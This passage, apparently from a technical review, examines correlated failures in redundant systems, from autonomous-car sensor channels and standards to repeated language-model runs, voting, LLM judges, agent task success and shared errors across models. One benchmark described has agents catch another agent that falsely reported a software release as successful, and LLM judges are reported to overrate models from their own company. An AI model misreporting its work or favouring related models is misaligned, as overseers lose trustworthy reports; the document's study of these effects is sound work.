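Two channels can't settle a disagreement by majority vote. If the car brakes whenever either one reports an obstacle, it brakes for the false detections of both. Weast considers this unnecessary braking mainly a matter of comfort, as long as other drivers keep a safe distance, whereas the 2017 paper counts a sudden stop at high speed as a danger.

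Mobileye still uses this argument. Its *True Redundancy* estimates that validation requires tens of thousands of hours of data, compared with hundreds of millions for cars that merge all sensor data before building a model of their surroundings. Its safety methodology description says that dividing the system by sensor type "increases the 'independence'" of the channels, and that the chance of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' chances of missing it. Multiplying these chances requires a much stronger assumption than increased independence, because separate sensors can make failures less dependent without making them independent enough for the product to be accurate.

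### BMW's vote among three sensors

BMW uses the same multiplication but adds a model of what the sensors have in common. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the analysis behind the company's Personal Pilot L3, which lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In the paper's simplified design, camera, lidar and radar each feed a separate tracking network, and the car makes an emergency stop if at least two of the three channels request one. Developers train the three networks on separate data to make simultaneous failures less likely.

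One example, with invented numbers, shows what the vote could save. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues estimate each failure probability as

(failures + 1) / (trials + 2)

so that a clean record doesn't lead to an estimate of zero. This gives 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, at least two of them miss a pedestrian with probability 1.1 in 100,000. Supporting the same figure by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many.

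Assuming a correlation of 0.01 between each pair of sensors would make the result three to six times as high. The 1,000 encounters could hardly reveal such a correlation, because the chance that they would include even one joint miss is less than one in ten.

Werling and colleagues start by assuming independence, then look for shared causes. For example, radar and lidar software both sometimes have difficulty distinguishing stationary objects from the background. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of stationary objects and 0.01% of moving ones, and one object in ten is stationary. Multiplying the sensors' overall miss rates gives a prediction that both will miss about 1.2 objects in a million. If the sensors fail independently within each group, the true figure is 10 in a million, because nearly all the joint misses involve stationary objects.

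BMW's remedy is to estimate each sensor's performance separately for each type of scenario. On a test track, engineers vary conditions such as the angle of a stopped car and the speed of the approaching one, and measure which conditions affect how far away a sensor detects the stopped car. They enter the important conditions into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables pointing to it. Werling and colleagues say fault trees proved too coarse for this because events in them are either true or false and shared influences are hard to represent.

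This approach still assumes independence, but only after the scenario and the listed conditions are fixed. This is more plausible than Mobileye's assumption, and engineers can improve it by adding shared causes to the list as they identify them. It does not account for unlisted causes. Reliability engineers would normally cover those with a beta factor, but Werling and colleagues point out that sensor failures are too rare to estimate one.

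The three calculations compare as follows. The last column shows what happens to each if every pair of channels has an error correlation of 0.01:

| Calculation | Channels | Failure probability of each channel | Whole system, if independent | Whole system, with ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | 3, majority vote | 1.3 in 100,000 per hour, for each kind of error | 1 in a billion per hour | 260 to 780 in a billion |
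| Weast | 2, both must fail | 1 in 10,000 per hour | 1 in 100 million per hour | 1 in a million |
| Werling and colleagues | 3, majority vote | 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002 per encounter | 1.1 in 100,000 per encounter | 3.5 to 6.7 in 100,000 |

### How often separate image classifiers fail together

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured the correlation directly, in an early experiment with small image classifiers. They trained pairs of networks on two standard collections, one of handwritten letters and one of small photographs of animals and machines. The two networks in a pair had either the same training images or none in common, the same or different architectures, and the same or different methods for choosing their initial weights. The correlation hardly depended on anything except the training images:

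| Training images | Error correlation, letters | Error correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Separate | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

Every statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the networks failed independently. Even when the two networks were trained on separate images, one misread about 62% of the letters that the other misread, compared with about 10% of all letters.

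To make the networks' errors less alike, Gottschalk and his co-authors added a training penalty that applied when one network gave weight to the other's wrong answer. A strong penalty pushed the correlation for letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty worked better, lowering the correlation to about 0.5 and raising the accuracy of the combined pair by almost one percentage point.

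Different views of an object helped more. In another experiment, five networks each saw the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation fell to about 0.25. All five failed on 3% of digits, still about thirty times the rate expected from their individual error rates if they had failed independently.

These networks were simple and made far more mistakes than would be acceptable in a car's perception system. The correlations between their errors don't transfer directly to networks that fail once in 10,000 hours, and Gottschalk and his co-authors warn that their findings don't directly apply to physically different sensors such as cameras, lidar and radar. The experiment still shows that separate training data and architectures are not enough to make networks fail independently.

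There is also little reason to expect the correlation to disappear as errors become rarer. When the researchers sorted the images by how confident the two networks were, the correlation was close to 1 among the most confident answers and between 0.23 and 0.45 among the least confident. Part of this comes from the sorting, since two networks that are both very confident usually give the same answer. Mislabelled images could contribute too. The pattern is still discouraging, because most of the errors that remain in a safe perception system are confident ones.

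### Why a low correlation is so hard to prove

Gottschalk and his co-authors estimate that developers would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled images to demonstrate that a car is safer than human drivers. Using two independent subsystems would reduce this to about 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between the subsystems would raise it to about 37 billion.

A developer could try to avoid this by first proving that the correlation is lower. Let q be the highest acceptable probability that both subsystems fail. If they are independent, each may fail with probability √q. For multiplication to be roughly right, the correlation must then be no larger than about √q. But an estimate of a correlation from N trials has a standard error of about 1/√N, even if the true correlation is zero. To rule out anything above √q, the developer therefore needs

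z/√N ≤ √q, or N ≥ z²/q

where z depends on the confidence level. For the levels that Gottschalk and his co-authors consider, z² lies between about 3 and 14. Testing the complete system directly, without a single failure, takes between 3/q and 9/q trials. The proof of low correlation therefore takes about as much data as the test that it was supposed to replace.

For Weast's two channels, q is 1 in 100 million, so the proof would take about 300 million hours. About 30,000 failure-free hours per channel would support its individual rate, which fits Mobileye's figure of tens of thousands. But even if the correlation were 0.01, a test of that length would have only about a 3% chance of including a joint failure.

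### Evidence from cameras, radar and lidar

Newer work supports part of Mobileye's physical reasoning. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compares camera and lidar detectors on pedestrians. Distance reduced the camera detectors' success more, while the lidar detectors depended more on the pedestrians' attributes and were more likely to find those who were moving. Cameras and lidar therefore have different difficulty functions, and lidar's lower success with stationary pedestrians agrees with BMW's concern about stationary objects. *VaLID* (2024) reports that on KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings, each type of detector often finds objects the other misses.

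Such results show that a second sensor is useful, but they come from detectors that routinely miss objects. Joint failures that occur once in 100 million hours would probably involve stranger situations, which are rare in recordings of ordinary traffic. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures disagreement between camera and lidar detectors object by object. Disagreement reveals cases in which one sensor could compensate for the other's error. Objects that both detectors miss produce no disagreement, so finding them requires labels from another source.

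Sensors also share equipment and software. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls independent failure a reasonable assumption for isolated environmental conditions, such as sunlight that blinds the camera while the radar keeps working. That assumption can fail if software freezes or delays data before the car combines the sensors' results, or if a calibration error misaligns their measurements. Each sensor can still appear to work normally when this happens. Mobileye's separate models of the surroundings should help with some of these faults, but only if the two channels don't share the faulty software or calibration.

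A different solution is to pair the network with a backup that doesn't learn. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a conventional lidar algorithm that is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at least kx + b tall, where x is the obstacle's distance and k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. They derive a maximum safe speed from this guarantee. If the network misses an obstacle that the algorithm detects, the safety software requests a new plan that avoids it and stops the car if it doesn't receive one.

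Where the guarantee applies, this avoids the need to estimate a correlation, because the backup works whether or not the network does. However, the algorithm detects that an obstacle exists but not what it is, low or distant objects can fall outside the guarantee, and the lidar has to work.

### A failure rate needs an operational profile

A network's failure probability depends on how often each input occurs, which is P(x) in Pai's formula, as well as on the network's answers. All these calculations nevertheless treat it as a fixed property of the network. In the runway-sign example, the network missed 7.5% of images when it rained during one taxi operation in ten. If the airline moves the aircraft to an airport where it rains during three in ten, the same network would miss 12.5% and no longer meet its requirement.

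Identical copies of a network can fail at different rates in different places. Pooling their records gives the average rate for the mix of places where they have run, and that average can be wrong for every one of those places.

Developers usually define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. BMW's domain, for instance, is low-speed traffic jams on motorways. The failure rate also depends on how often each condition occurs, since two airports within the same domain can have different amounts of rain. The operational profile gives these frequencies. Pai warns that they can drift, so a failure probability is valid only as long as the distribution of inputs stays stable.

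BMW estimates how often each scenario occurs separately from how well the system handles it. Customers' cars record the frequencies, while test-track experiments and a smaller fleet with the new sensors provide the performance data. Engineers multiply each scenario's frequency by the probability of failure in that scenario, then add the results to get the overall failure rate. They can update the frequencies when traffic changes without repeating every experiment, but they need new performance data if they change the sensors or retrain the networks.

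Public test sets are a poor substitute for data from the conditions in which a product will operate. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) describes a vote among four lidar networks on two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. The combined detections matched most of the labelled cars in KITTI but fewer than half of those in nuScenes. Shorter training on nuScenes may explain part of the difference. The paper concludes that its measurements are specific to the detectors tested and that evidence for a product has to come from that product's own operational design domain. It also cautions that there can be fewer independent observations than recorded sequences, since several sequences may come from one drive.

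### What the standards say about such rates

Current standards leave most of this calculation to the developer. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, uses failure rates for random hardware faults and otherwise requires engineers to correct the errors they find. Werling and colleagues object that no perception system can detect every pedestrian with certainty, however many errors its developers correct. The standard also lets developers lower the integrity level of redundant channels only if each channel meets the original safety requirement by itself, which a channel with occasional misses cannot do.

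A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but perceives or decides badly. For highly automated cars, it suggests dividing the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into performance targets for its components, but Werling and colleagues find it vague about how to do so. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to artificial intelligence. Werling and colleagues say it assumes that someone has already derived the error rates the AI component must achieve, so it doesn't clarify how to divide the risk.

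Aviation has a similar gap. According to Pai, the available guidance on machine learning in aircraft doesn't explain how to derive a network's required performance from a safety target. His method has already informed the committees drafting industry standards.

Outside these industries, the main document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469. It reviews risk factors, methods and processes for using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to protect against an AI system, and using AI to design safety functions. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will add them, with separate parts for guidance and examples. BSI, the British standards body, describes the scope as unchanged. Both scopes list methods and risk factors rather than numerical failure rates. The comment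 period for the draft of the examples closed in April 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

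## Experiments that run one model many times

Giving the same input to two identical copies is equivalent to giving it to one copy twice. A researcher can therefore test how copies fail together using a single model. Language models suit such experiments because each run takes little compute and repeated runs give different answers.

### Why repeated runs differ

Runs differ mainly because the software picks each piece of text at random, using the model's probabilities. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) describes the common settings. The software replaces each probability p with a number proportional to p^(1/T), where T is the temperature, so a lower temperature favours likely pieces more strongly. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first comes up 60% of the time at temperature 1, 69% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most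 likely pieces. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likely pieces whose probabilities total more than a threshold.

Repeated runs on a shared server often differ even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely piece. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. In arithmetic that keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each result rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first and then the 1,000 gives 1,001. A server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change how the chip splits up its long sums. The resulting tiny differences can change which of two nearly tied pieces ranks first, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different text.

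One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Even at temperature 0, the failure probability θ(x) can lie strictly between 0 and 1 on inputs where the model's top candidate tokens are nearly tied.

### Voting over runs

Developers often run a model several times and return the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. If each run is right 70% of the time and the runs are independent, a majority of three runs will be right 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven will be right 92% of the time.

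That calculation is valid only if the 0.7 holds on every question. In practice, the benefit of voting depends on how much θ(x) varies across questions, which the error correlation ρ measures.

### Ten ratings of the same answer

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) measured this correlation for models that act as judges. Each judge saw a reasoning question and a candidate answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. Under two of the three prompts, it also saw a reference answer. Seven downloadable models with 1 to 32 billion weights rated every item ten times at temperature 0.7, and human labels served as the ground truth.

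On a set of 150 items, about half of them correct, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93 in all 21 combinations of model and prompt. By the effective-number formula, ten ratings were therefore equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Zhang and Martinez calculated the correlation separately for correct and incorrect candidate answers, so it reflects differences in how hard the items were to judge, not judges' tendency to accept correct answers more often.

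More ratings would hardly have helped. For the most consistent model under the standard prompt, going from ten to twenty ratings raises the effective number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123. A harder set of 100 items gave lower correlations in some cases, but even there, any number of ratings would have been worth at most 3.13 independent ones. Model size made no apparent difference, as the two highest correlations under the standard prompt came from models with 1 billion and 26 billion weights.

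A simulation shows what this does to voting. Zhang and Martinez generated ratings from an artificial judge that wrongly accepts 15% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones, and varied only the correlation:

| Correlation between ratings | Items classified correctly by one rating | By a majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.3% | 99.6% |
| 0.25 | 86.5% | 92.7% |
| 0.50 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
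| 0.75 | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| 0.90 | 86.5% | 86.5% |

On the balanced set, every real judge belonged in the last three rows.

The correlation also makes agreement between repeated ratings a poor guide to a judge's accuracy. A standard statistical model estimates error rates from how often repeated ratings disagree, assuming they are independent once the true label is fixed. If a judge makes the same mistake ten times, this method therefore counts ten independent pieces of evidence for the wrong label. Zhang and Martinez applied the method to all 42 combinations of model, prompt and item set. It underestimated the total error rate every time, and its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the true value.

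Under one prompt, the judge models also rated each item's difficulty. Those ratings explained at most 35% of the excess variation, and less than 15% for four of the six models for which the comparison was possible.

### Thirty estimates of the same quantity

A high correlation can arise because the runs influence one another or share some hidden random factor, or because some inputs are much harder than others, even if the runs are independent on each input. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) separated these two explanations using Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 such questions from fifteen downloadable models.

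Fortuna and Bertalanič measured each error in orders of magnitude, so that an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1, and split it into three parts:

error = μ + cⱼ + u

Here μ is the model's average bias over all questions, cⱼ is the additional error that all its runs share on question j, and u is the deviation of a single run. The correlation between two runs is the variance of cⱼ divided by the combined variance of cⱼ and u.

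The correlation between error sizes was 0.906 for two runs of the same model, so averaging thirty runs is equivalent to averaging about 1.1 independent ones. For runs of two different models it was 0.591, still high enough to matter for panels of different models. Correlated error sizes limit the benefit of averaging in the same way as correlated yes-or-no failures.

Once the question was fixed, the correlation almost disappeared. The deviations u of two runs had a correlation between −0.010 and 0.032, depending on the model. Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that this correlation is zero, and the results fit that assumption very closely.

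Averaging therefore removes u but leaves μ + cⱼ unchanged, whether the developer uses the mean, the median or a trimmed mean. Combining thirty runs reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single run. If the errors on each question had been the same size but equally likely to be too high or too low, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

The obvious remedies did little to reduce the teams' error. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 0.8 or 1.0 changed it by about 1% at most. Letting the runs read one another's answers and revise them over three rounds reduced the spread within a team by 93% but barely changed the shared error.

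These models were weak at the task. A single run came within the right order of magnitude on only 12–34% of questions, and 11 of the 15 models had fewer than 15 billion weights. Stronger models would make smaller errors, but the experiment doesn't show whether those errors would be less correlated.

### From repeated runs to deployed copies

All these experiments give every run the same input by design, whereas deployed copies mostly receive different ones. Let s be the share of occasions on which two copies receive the same input, and suppose that on all other occasions their inputs are independent. Averaging over the two cases gives

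P(both fail) = p² + sρp(1 − p)

so the correlation between two deployed copies is sρ, not ρ.

Suppose a model fails on 1% of inputs and ρ is 0.9. If one copy checks another's work on the same input, s is 1 and both fail on about 9,000 inputs in a million, compared with 100 if their failures were independent. If two copies serve unrelated users who send the same input one time in a thousand, s is 0.001 and both fail about 109 times in a million. The same laboratory result therefore matters a great deal when one copy checks another, but very little when the copies serve unrelated users.

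Repeated runs can measure ρ very precisely, but they contain no information about s, which has to come from fleet records.

### Whether reasoning makes errors more alike

With more than two possible answers, the result of a vote also depends on whether the wrong runs agree. Suppose a model is right in three runs out of eight. If the other five runs give five different answers, the correct answer wins with three votes, but if four of them give the same wrong answer, that answer wins with four.

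Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested what this does to wrong answers. He used two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights, and ran each version eight times on every problem in five benchmarks. He then calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide:

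| Benchmark | 8B model, reasoning on | 8B, off | 32B model, on | 32B, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 51% | 38% | 49% | 30% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 26% | 14% | 19% | 10% |
| AMC (mathematics) | 25% | 22% | 59% | 16% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, four options) | 77% | 65% | 74% | 61% |
| MMLU-Pro (general, ten options) | 75% | 60% | 77% | 59% |

Reasoning raised the figure in all ten comparisons. Some individual differences are uncertain, especially the large one on AMC, where few problems produced enough errors to compare. A model that reasons also gets fewer problems wrong, so the two figures in each pair come from different sets of problems. Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where both versions had made at least two errors, and reasoning again raised the figure in all nine cases with enough data.

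Despite this, voting remains almost as useful. On average, the models got fewer than half of their runs right on 37% of problems without reasoning and on 14% with it. Voting also has fewer errors to correct when a model reasons, and the two effects roughly cancel. On MATH-500, voting among eight runs recovered about a quarter of the accuracy that a single run had lost, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

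Giving more weight to confident runs does not seem to solve the remaining problems. Althoubi tried seven such methods on eight models and five benchmarks, 280 combinations in all, and none beat plain majority voting once he had corrected for the number of comparisons. Similarly, Zenn and Geiping found that the probability a model assigns to a whole response does not reliably indicate which of several responses to one prompt is correct.

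### Whether varied prompts help

If runs share errors because they share an approach, different instructions might lead them to take different approaches. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried this in a competition with 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. His system ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b eight times on each problem and took a weighted vote. With one standard prompt, it averaged 39.3 correct answers over 21 submissions.

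He then wrote three alternative prompts, which told the model to start with small cases, to work backwards or to classify the problem first. Mixing them with the standard prompt gave scores of 40, 40 and 38. Used alone, the alternatives scored 37, 39 and 36. A fourth alternative, which told the model to write code first, scored 41, then 38 and 34 when he repeated it. A large gain from the alternative prompts is unlikely, but the standard system's scores ranged from 34 to 42, so a single submission could not have revealed a gain of one or two problems.

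Nitarach explains the failure by arguing that random sampling had already made the runs independent. His evidence is a set of 19 correlation estimates, all of them negative. But he computed each estimate from the attempts at a single problem, taking the success rate p from those same attempts. If v of N attempts are right, his formula becomes

(v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − (v/N)²) / ((v/N)(1 − v/N)) = −1/(N − 1)

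whatever v is. That gives −0.14 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three, which are the values he reports. The estimates depend only on the number of attempts and would have come out the same for any model. He also had to leave out every problem on which all attempts succeeded or all failed, and those are the problems where a correlation would show.

The competition's hosts published figures that give better evidence. With 20 attempts at each problem, the same model finds the right answer at least once on about 45 or 46 of the 50. Voting among eight attempts scored 39.3. Part of the gap exists because 20 attempts give the model more chances than eight, but on several problems the right answer probably appeared among the eight and lost the vote to a more common wrong answer. Varying the prompts did not fix this, but a method that can recognise a correct answer might.

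### A million steps without an error

Voting can also work extremely well. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting each move wrong would make about a thousand mistakes.

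Meyerson and colleagues made every move a separate task. Each run of the model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 mini, received the positions of the disks, the previous move and a written strategy, and returned one move and the resulting positions. The system kept drawing answers until one had three more votes than any other. If a run is wrong with probability θ and there is only one competing wrong answer, the correct one wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

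1 / (1 + (θ/(1 − θ))^k)

With θ = 0.001 and k = 3, the vote fails about once in a billion moves, so the system has a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle. It solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

The calculation assumes that every move is equally hard. To check this assumption, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found none on which both runs were wrong. By the rule of three, this result only bounds the rate of double errors at 3 in 10,000. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, that bound allows a correlation of up to about 0.3, which could have ruined the attempt. For example, if θ were 0.3 on one move in 300 and zero on the rest, the average would still be 1 in 1,000, but the vote would choose wrongly about 255 times.

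The million-move run is much stronger evidence, and it shows that the errors were not quite independent. If they had been, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. This happened on many more moves when the software accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Some moves were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. The system therefore discarded overlong and misformatted answers and drew new ones, which removed some of the shared errors.

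Voting succeeded here because most errors were random slips that rarely recurred in the next run. The prompt contained the strategy, so the model didn't need any insight its weights might lack, and each move was simple enough that the correct one was always the most likely answer. A model that misjudges a Fermi question lacks the relevant knowledge in every run, so its most likely answer is wrong and voting doesn't correct it.

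Voting works only if θ is below one half on every step, not just on average. A single move with θ = 0.6 would have cut the chance of solving the whole puzzle to 23%. Voting also requires someone to divide the task into such steps, and few tasks have a known strategy for every step. Meyerson and colleagues describe their early attempts to have models divide tasks as promising, but they tried this only on multiplying large numbers.

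### Steps as components in series

Without voting, the steps of a long task resemble components in series, because all of them have to work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. He used data from METR, an organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks and recorded how long people needed for each.

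Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Its success rate is then exp(−λt), the same formula used for a pump's reliability, where λ is the failure rate and t is the time a person would take. Each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

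If the model is right, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, of its half-life, a ratio of about 3.1 between the two lengths. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, METR estimated an 80% length of 15 minutes and a half-life of 59 minutes, a ratio of about four. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's own account of the data, gives a ratio of four to six across AI models.

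Ratios that large suggest a failure rate that falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that allows for this,

exp(−(t/c)^κ)

where c sets the time scale and κ is 1 for a constant failure rate and below 1 for a falling one. He obtained values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. A ratio of four to six corresponds to a κ between 0.63 and 0.82, so the two results agree. Ord changed his mind and now thinks that agents' failure rates probably decline as a task goes on.

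That conclusion may go too far, for a reason Ord had raised in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant failure rate of 0.1 per hour and the other half a constant rate of 2 per hour. The agent then succeeds on 52% of one-hour tasks. A single constant rate would predict 27% success on two-hour tasks, but the agent succeeds on 42%, because most of its successes come from the tasks with the lower rate. The failure rate therefore seems to fall, although it is constant within every task.

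Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any curve of the type METR fits, if it declines slowly enough, could come either from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates or from tasks in which the failure rate rises. No amount of data with one run per task can distinguish the two.

Repeated runs can show how much tasks differ. METR ran its agents several times on each task, and Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of these sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Agents, like judges, tend to repeat both their successes and their failures on the same input.

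Zhao uses this agreement to estimate how the failure rate changes within a task. If the rate is constant within each task and tasks of different lengths are otherwise comparable, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. The data did not support a falling rate, and for several of the strongest agents they suggested a rising one.

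All of this assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic. The model received a starting number and two lists, and had to repeatedly multiply by the next number in one list and add the next number in the other. A 48-step chain began with the same 24 steps as a shorter one. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps was about 31 percentage points lower when the chain had 96 steps than when it had 48.

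The steps were identical, so the failure rate of a step depends on the task around it. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for most of the effect in Qwen3-8B and about half of it in gpt-oss-20b. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to roughly that of a 24-step chain. This supports Meyerson and colleagues' decision to give every move its own short prompt. Engineers therefore cannot calculate the failure rate of a real task from that of a single step measured in isolation.

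### Failures that cluster within a task

The steps of a task can also fail together. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents supplied outdated or contradictory information. For example, a model might have to notice that a colleague had wrongly reported a software release as successful, undo the release and hand the job on. Each task had about five checks, and the model passed only if it met all of them.

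Lai and colleagues compared the pass rates with those expected if the checks failed independently:

| Model | Checks met | Tasks passed | Expected if checks failed independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.7% | 28.7% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.0% | 25.2% | 10.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 55.8% | 21.8% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 38.8% | 8.5% | 1.6% |

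All 15 models passed at least twice as many tasks as independence predicts. Failures that tend to coincide make backups less useful, but they help a system in series, where every part must work. If two required checks each fail 40% of the time, a model passes 36% of tasks when the failures are independent and 60% when they always coincide, because the same number of failures then affects fewer tasks. Multiplying the success rates of an agent's steps can therefore underestimate how often the agent succeeds, while multiplying the failure rates of its backups underestimates how often they all fail.

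The clustering was strongest on short tasks. Where the reference solution took nine steps or fewer, one failed check made another significantly more likely in 11 of the 15 models, and more than twice as likely in Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5. Where the solution took twelve steps or more, the effect almost disappeared. Lai and colleagues conclude that an early mistake triggers a series of others in short tasks, while failures accumulate gradually in long ones.

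Differences in difficulty between the short tasks could produce the same pattern even if no failure caused another, just as hard inputs make separate programs fail together. Running each model many times on the same task would help distinguish the two explanations. If failed checks still clustered in some runs of the same task but not in others, differences in difficulty could not be the whole cause.

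## Comparisons of errors across different models

The standard remedy for common-mode failure is diversity, which here means replacing some copies of a model with different models. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs still failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) applies this finding to panels of AI systems and argues that developers have to measure diversity instead of assuming it.

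Errors are less correlated between different models than between repeated runs of one model, but the gain from using different models is small. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured a correlation of 0.591 between different models in their Fermi experiment. At that correlation, thirty answers would be worth 1.65 independent ones, compared with 1.1 for runs of one model.

### How often two models give the same wrong answer

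Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, they took every pair of models and looked only at the questions that both got wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
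| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance.

This figure differs from the error correlation ρ, which measures whether two models fail on the same questions, even if their wrong answers differ. Matching wrong answers are a separate problem because they look like confirmation, whereas different answers show the user that at least one model is wrong.

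The chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true of a well-written exam. If one of the three wrong options on each HELM question attracted about three-quarters of the wrong answers, two models that chose independently would agree on 60% of the questions they both got wrong. High agreement therefore shows that the same wrong options mislead different models, but not that the models resemble each other in any deeper way.

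Kim and colleagues then estimated which pairs of models agree most on wrong answers. On Hugging Face, pairs from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and pairs with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they had different makers and designs. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

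More accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes, which is a problem for anyone assembling a panel, because the most accurate models are the ones worth including. The questions may explain part of this overlap. A very accurate model misses mainly the hardest questions, the most misleading ones and those with a wrong answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer count as making the same mistake.

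Models with different names can also be near-copies of each other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

To see what shared errors do in practice, Kim and colleagues used some models to mark the others' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked as correct any wrong answer it would have given itself. They also simulated twenty firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of that gap is legitimate, since every firm should turn down people who don't fit the job.

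A high correlation between models' errors is sometimes weak evidence of shared mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes and found a mean error correlation of 0.77. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Subtracting the same outcome from two models' forecasts is enough to make their errors correlate. If half the questions turn out yes, two forecasters who pick probabilities independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1 will have errors that correlate at 0.75. Spiro's figure is therefore not comparable with correlations based on whether each answer was right or wrong. Better evidence of shared mistakes is that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

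### Panels that vote

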